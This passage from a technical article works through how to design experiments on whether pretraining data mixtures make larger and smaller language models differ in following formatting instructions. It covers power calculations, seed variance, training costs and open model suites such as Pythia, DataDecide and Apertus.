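Invented compliance scores show why neither difference is enough by itself:

| What the mixture does | Small, ordinary | Large, ordinary | Small, reweighted | Large, reweighted | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causes the gap | 84 | 78 | 86 | 90 | +10 |
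| Affects both sizes equally | 84 | 78 | 90 | 84 | 0 |
| Has no effect | 84 | 78 | 84 | 78 | 0 |

In the second row, someone who trained only the large model would see a six-point gain and might wrongly conclude that the mixture caused the gap.

The interaction between model size and data mixture also cancels out some unavoidable differences between the sizes. Lambert and colleagues, for example, used lower learning rates for their larger models. If a low rate lowers the large model's score by three points with either mixture, the subtraction removes that effect. This works only if each size gets the same post-training with both mixtures.

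However, measuring in percentages can itself create an interaction. A rise from 50% to 60% and one from 90% to 93% are about the same size in log-odds (0.4), but the second is smaller in percentage points because there is less room to improve near 100%. If the large model is behind with one mixture and ahead with the other, as in the first row of the table, no change of scale can remove the interaction.

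The test should also include prompts that ask for a code fence, because a large model would do worse on those if only its default had changed. Prompts with an unrelated instruction, such as avoiding commas, would show whether the new mixture had improved instruction following in general.

### How many prompts the design needs

Suppose all four models comply about 80% of the time and their outcomes are independent. With n prompts for each model, the interaction has a standard error of

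SE = √( 4 × 0.8 × 0.2 / n )

With IFEval's 541 prompts, that is 3.4 percentage points. To have an 80% chance of detecting an interaction at the usual 5% level, the true value must be about 2.8 standard errors, which is 9.6 points. Detecting one of 5 points takes

n = 4 × 0.8 × 0.2 × (2.8 / 0.05)² ≈ 2,000 prompts

Detecting an interaction of 1.6 points, the size of the largest fall in the developers' IFEval scores, would take almost 20,000 prompts. Counting individual instructions instead of prompts doesn't solve this. *Online Dynamic Batching with Formal Guarantees for LLM Training* (2026), which uses IFEval to check a faster training method, lists 834 instructions in the 541 prompts, but instructions in the same prompt share one response, so they aren't independent tests.

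Giving all four models the same prompts helps more. If the correlation between any two models' outcomes is r, the variance of the estimated interaction is multiplied by 1 − r. If r is 0.5, the 541 prompts would be enough to detect an interaction of 6.8 points, and about 1,000 would be enough to detect one of 5 points.

Log-probabilities could reduce the number further, because they record small shifts that a pass-or-fail score misses. *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025) found that small models' answer probabilities predicted which training data would work best in a larger model at least as well as their accuracy did. The preference for a curly bracket over backticks is the same kind of measure.

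### Why one training run per model is too few

Testing on more prompts can't remove the variation caused by randomness in training. Two models with the same size and data can still differ because the random seed sets their initial parameters and the order of the training text. Magnusson and colleagues found that, even in 1B models, accuracy on most of their tests varied between seeds with a standard deviation of up to two points for some data mixtures.

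If τ is that standard deviation and k is the number of training runs for each combination of size and mixture, then

SE² = 4 × 0.8 × 0.2 / n + 4τ² / k

With τ at two points and 2,000 independent prompts, the design can detect these interactions:

| Training runs per combination | Smallest interaction detectable with 80% power |
|---|---|
| 1 | 12.3 points |
| 3 | 8.2 |
| 5 | 7.1 |
| 10 | 6.1 |

Getting back to 5 points would take ten runs per combination and 4,000 prompts. Format compliance may vary more or less between seeds than accuracy does. With only one run per combination, it would be impossible to measure this variation or to tell a lucky run from an effect of the mixture.

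Ettinger and colleagues put the cost of training Olmo 3 32B at about $2.75 million. Three full-scale runs with each of two mixtures would therefore cost about $16.5 million, not including runs of the smaller model.

A smaller experiment would change only the last part of pretraining. For OLMo 2, Ai2 tested maths data with "microanneals", which briefly train a nearly finished model on about half web text and half the data being tested, while lowering the learning rate towards zero. The 19 microanneals used 130 billion tokens in total, about 7 billion each, compared with 4 trillion for the 7B model's pretraining. Running microanneals on two model sizes, with fenced and bare JSON, would take little compute and could show whether late data affect the sizes differently. However, such short runs might not easily change a habit learned from trillions of earlier tokens.

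### Open models that could supply the parts

Researchers could also save money by using existing models instead of pretraining new ones. Magnusson and colleagues' DataDecide suite comes closest to the full design. Its 1,050 base models cover 25 data mixtures, 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, and three seeds, with a target of 100 training tokens per parameter. One mixture comes with and without its program code, and with and without Flan, a collection of instructions and responses. A researcher could give the relevant models the same post-training and then test their JSON output.

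Only the suite's 1B models have three complete runs, since the extra runs at other sizes stop after a quarter of the training. Even its largest models are too small to show an effect that appears only above 14 billion parameters, like the possible fall in Qwen3.

DataDecide tested its models on multiple-choice questions. For about 80% of pairs of data mixtures, the mixture that did better at 150 million parameters also did better at 1 billion. The other 20% changed order, which could mean that those mixtures suit different sizes or that their scores were close.

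Pythia has fewer mixtures but more control over size. Every size shares one tokenizer and one data order and has 154 public checkpoints, which is why *Learning to Read Out* (2026), a study of how models learn to produce words during pretraining, used it. Michaelov and Bergen used the suite to estimate how size and amount of training interact, but they had only one run per size. *PolyPythias* (2025) has since added 45 runs, which gives ten seeds at each of five sizes. Post-training those models would show how much format compliance varies with the random seed alone.

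A format study could copy the design of *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026), which uses both suites to compare social bias across ten seeds of a 410M Pythia model with bias across 25 DataDecide mixtures at 1B. If results vary much more across mixtures than across seeds, the data probably matter. But the two groups also differ in size and architecture, so a format study should take both the seeds and the mixtures from DataDecide. It would also need a second model size to compare larger and smaller models of the same family.

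| Suite | Sizes | What stays fixed | Main limit for this question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia and PolyPythias | 70M to 12B; ten seeds at five sizes | data, tokenizer | almost no variation in the mixture |
| DataDecide | 4M to 1B | tokens per parameter | small base models |
| OLMo 2 | 1B to 32B | most of the training recipe | some post-training differs by size |
| Olmo 3 | 7B and 32B | sources of data, training stages | one pretraining mixture |
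| Tülu 3 | 8B to 405B | most of the post-training | Meta keeps the pretraining data secret |

The newest fully open family is Apertus 1.5, released in October 2026 with 8B and 70B models. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports that the 8B model follows instructions better than every similar-sized model in its comparison, including Qwen3.5-9B, on IFEval, Multi-IF and IFBench. The 70B model trails the strongest open-weight models on most tests. Both comparisons are with other families, so they don't show that the 8B model beats the 70B model. Because its training data is open and its two sizes are far apart, the family would suit a search for formats that the 70B model follows less well than the 8B model.

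A few studies have pretrained models of several sizes on more than one data mixture, but they didn't measure how well the models follow formatting instructions. Zhao and colleagues found that models of two sizes settled on different formats, though no prompt had asked for one. *FineInstructions* compared two kinds of pretraining text at three model sizes and measured knowledge and response quality.

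The nearest to the decisive design is a second experiment by Springer, Advani and colleagues. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1 and 2.5 billion parameters on ordinary text, and on the same kind of text with short notes about its topic, setting and characters. The notes replaced some of the text, so the number of tokens stayed the same. Both groups then trained on Tülu 3's instruction data. In the second group, notes came before each response, but the team left them out of the training loss so that the models would keep the varied notes they had learned to write in pretraining. These are the scores for variety in stories, where higher means more varied:

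| Training | 0.6B | 1B | 2.5B | Largest minus smallest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 6.86 | 6.64 | 6.88 | 0.02 |
| With notes | 7.87 | 7.67 | 8.30 | 0.43 |

The interaction is 0.41, so the notes helped the largest model more than the smallest. But the notes were present in both stages of training, so the pretraining mixture may not be the only cause. A 1B model trained with notes only in post-training scored 7.06. Post-training alone therefore produced 0.42 of the 1.03 gain at that size, and the other 0.61 depended on the pretraining text. The same breakdown at 0.6B and 2.5B would show how much of the interaction came from pretraining.
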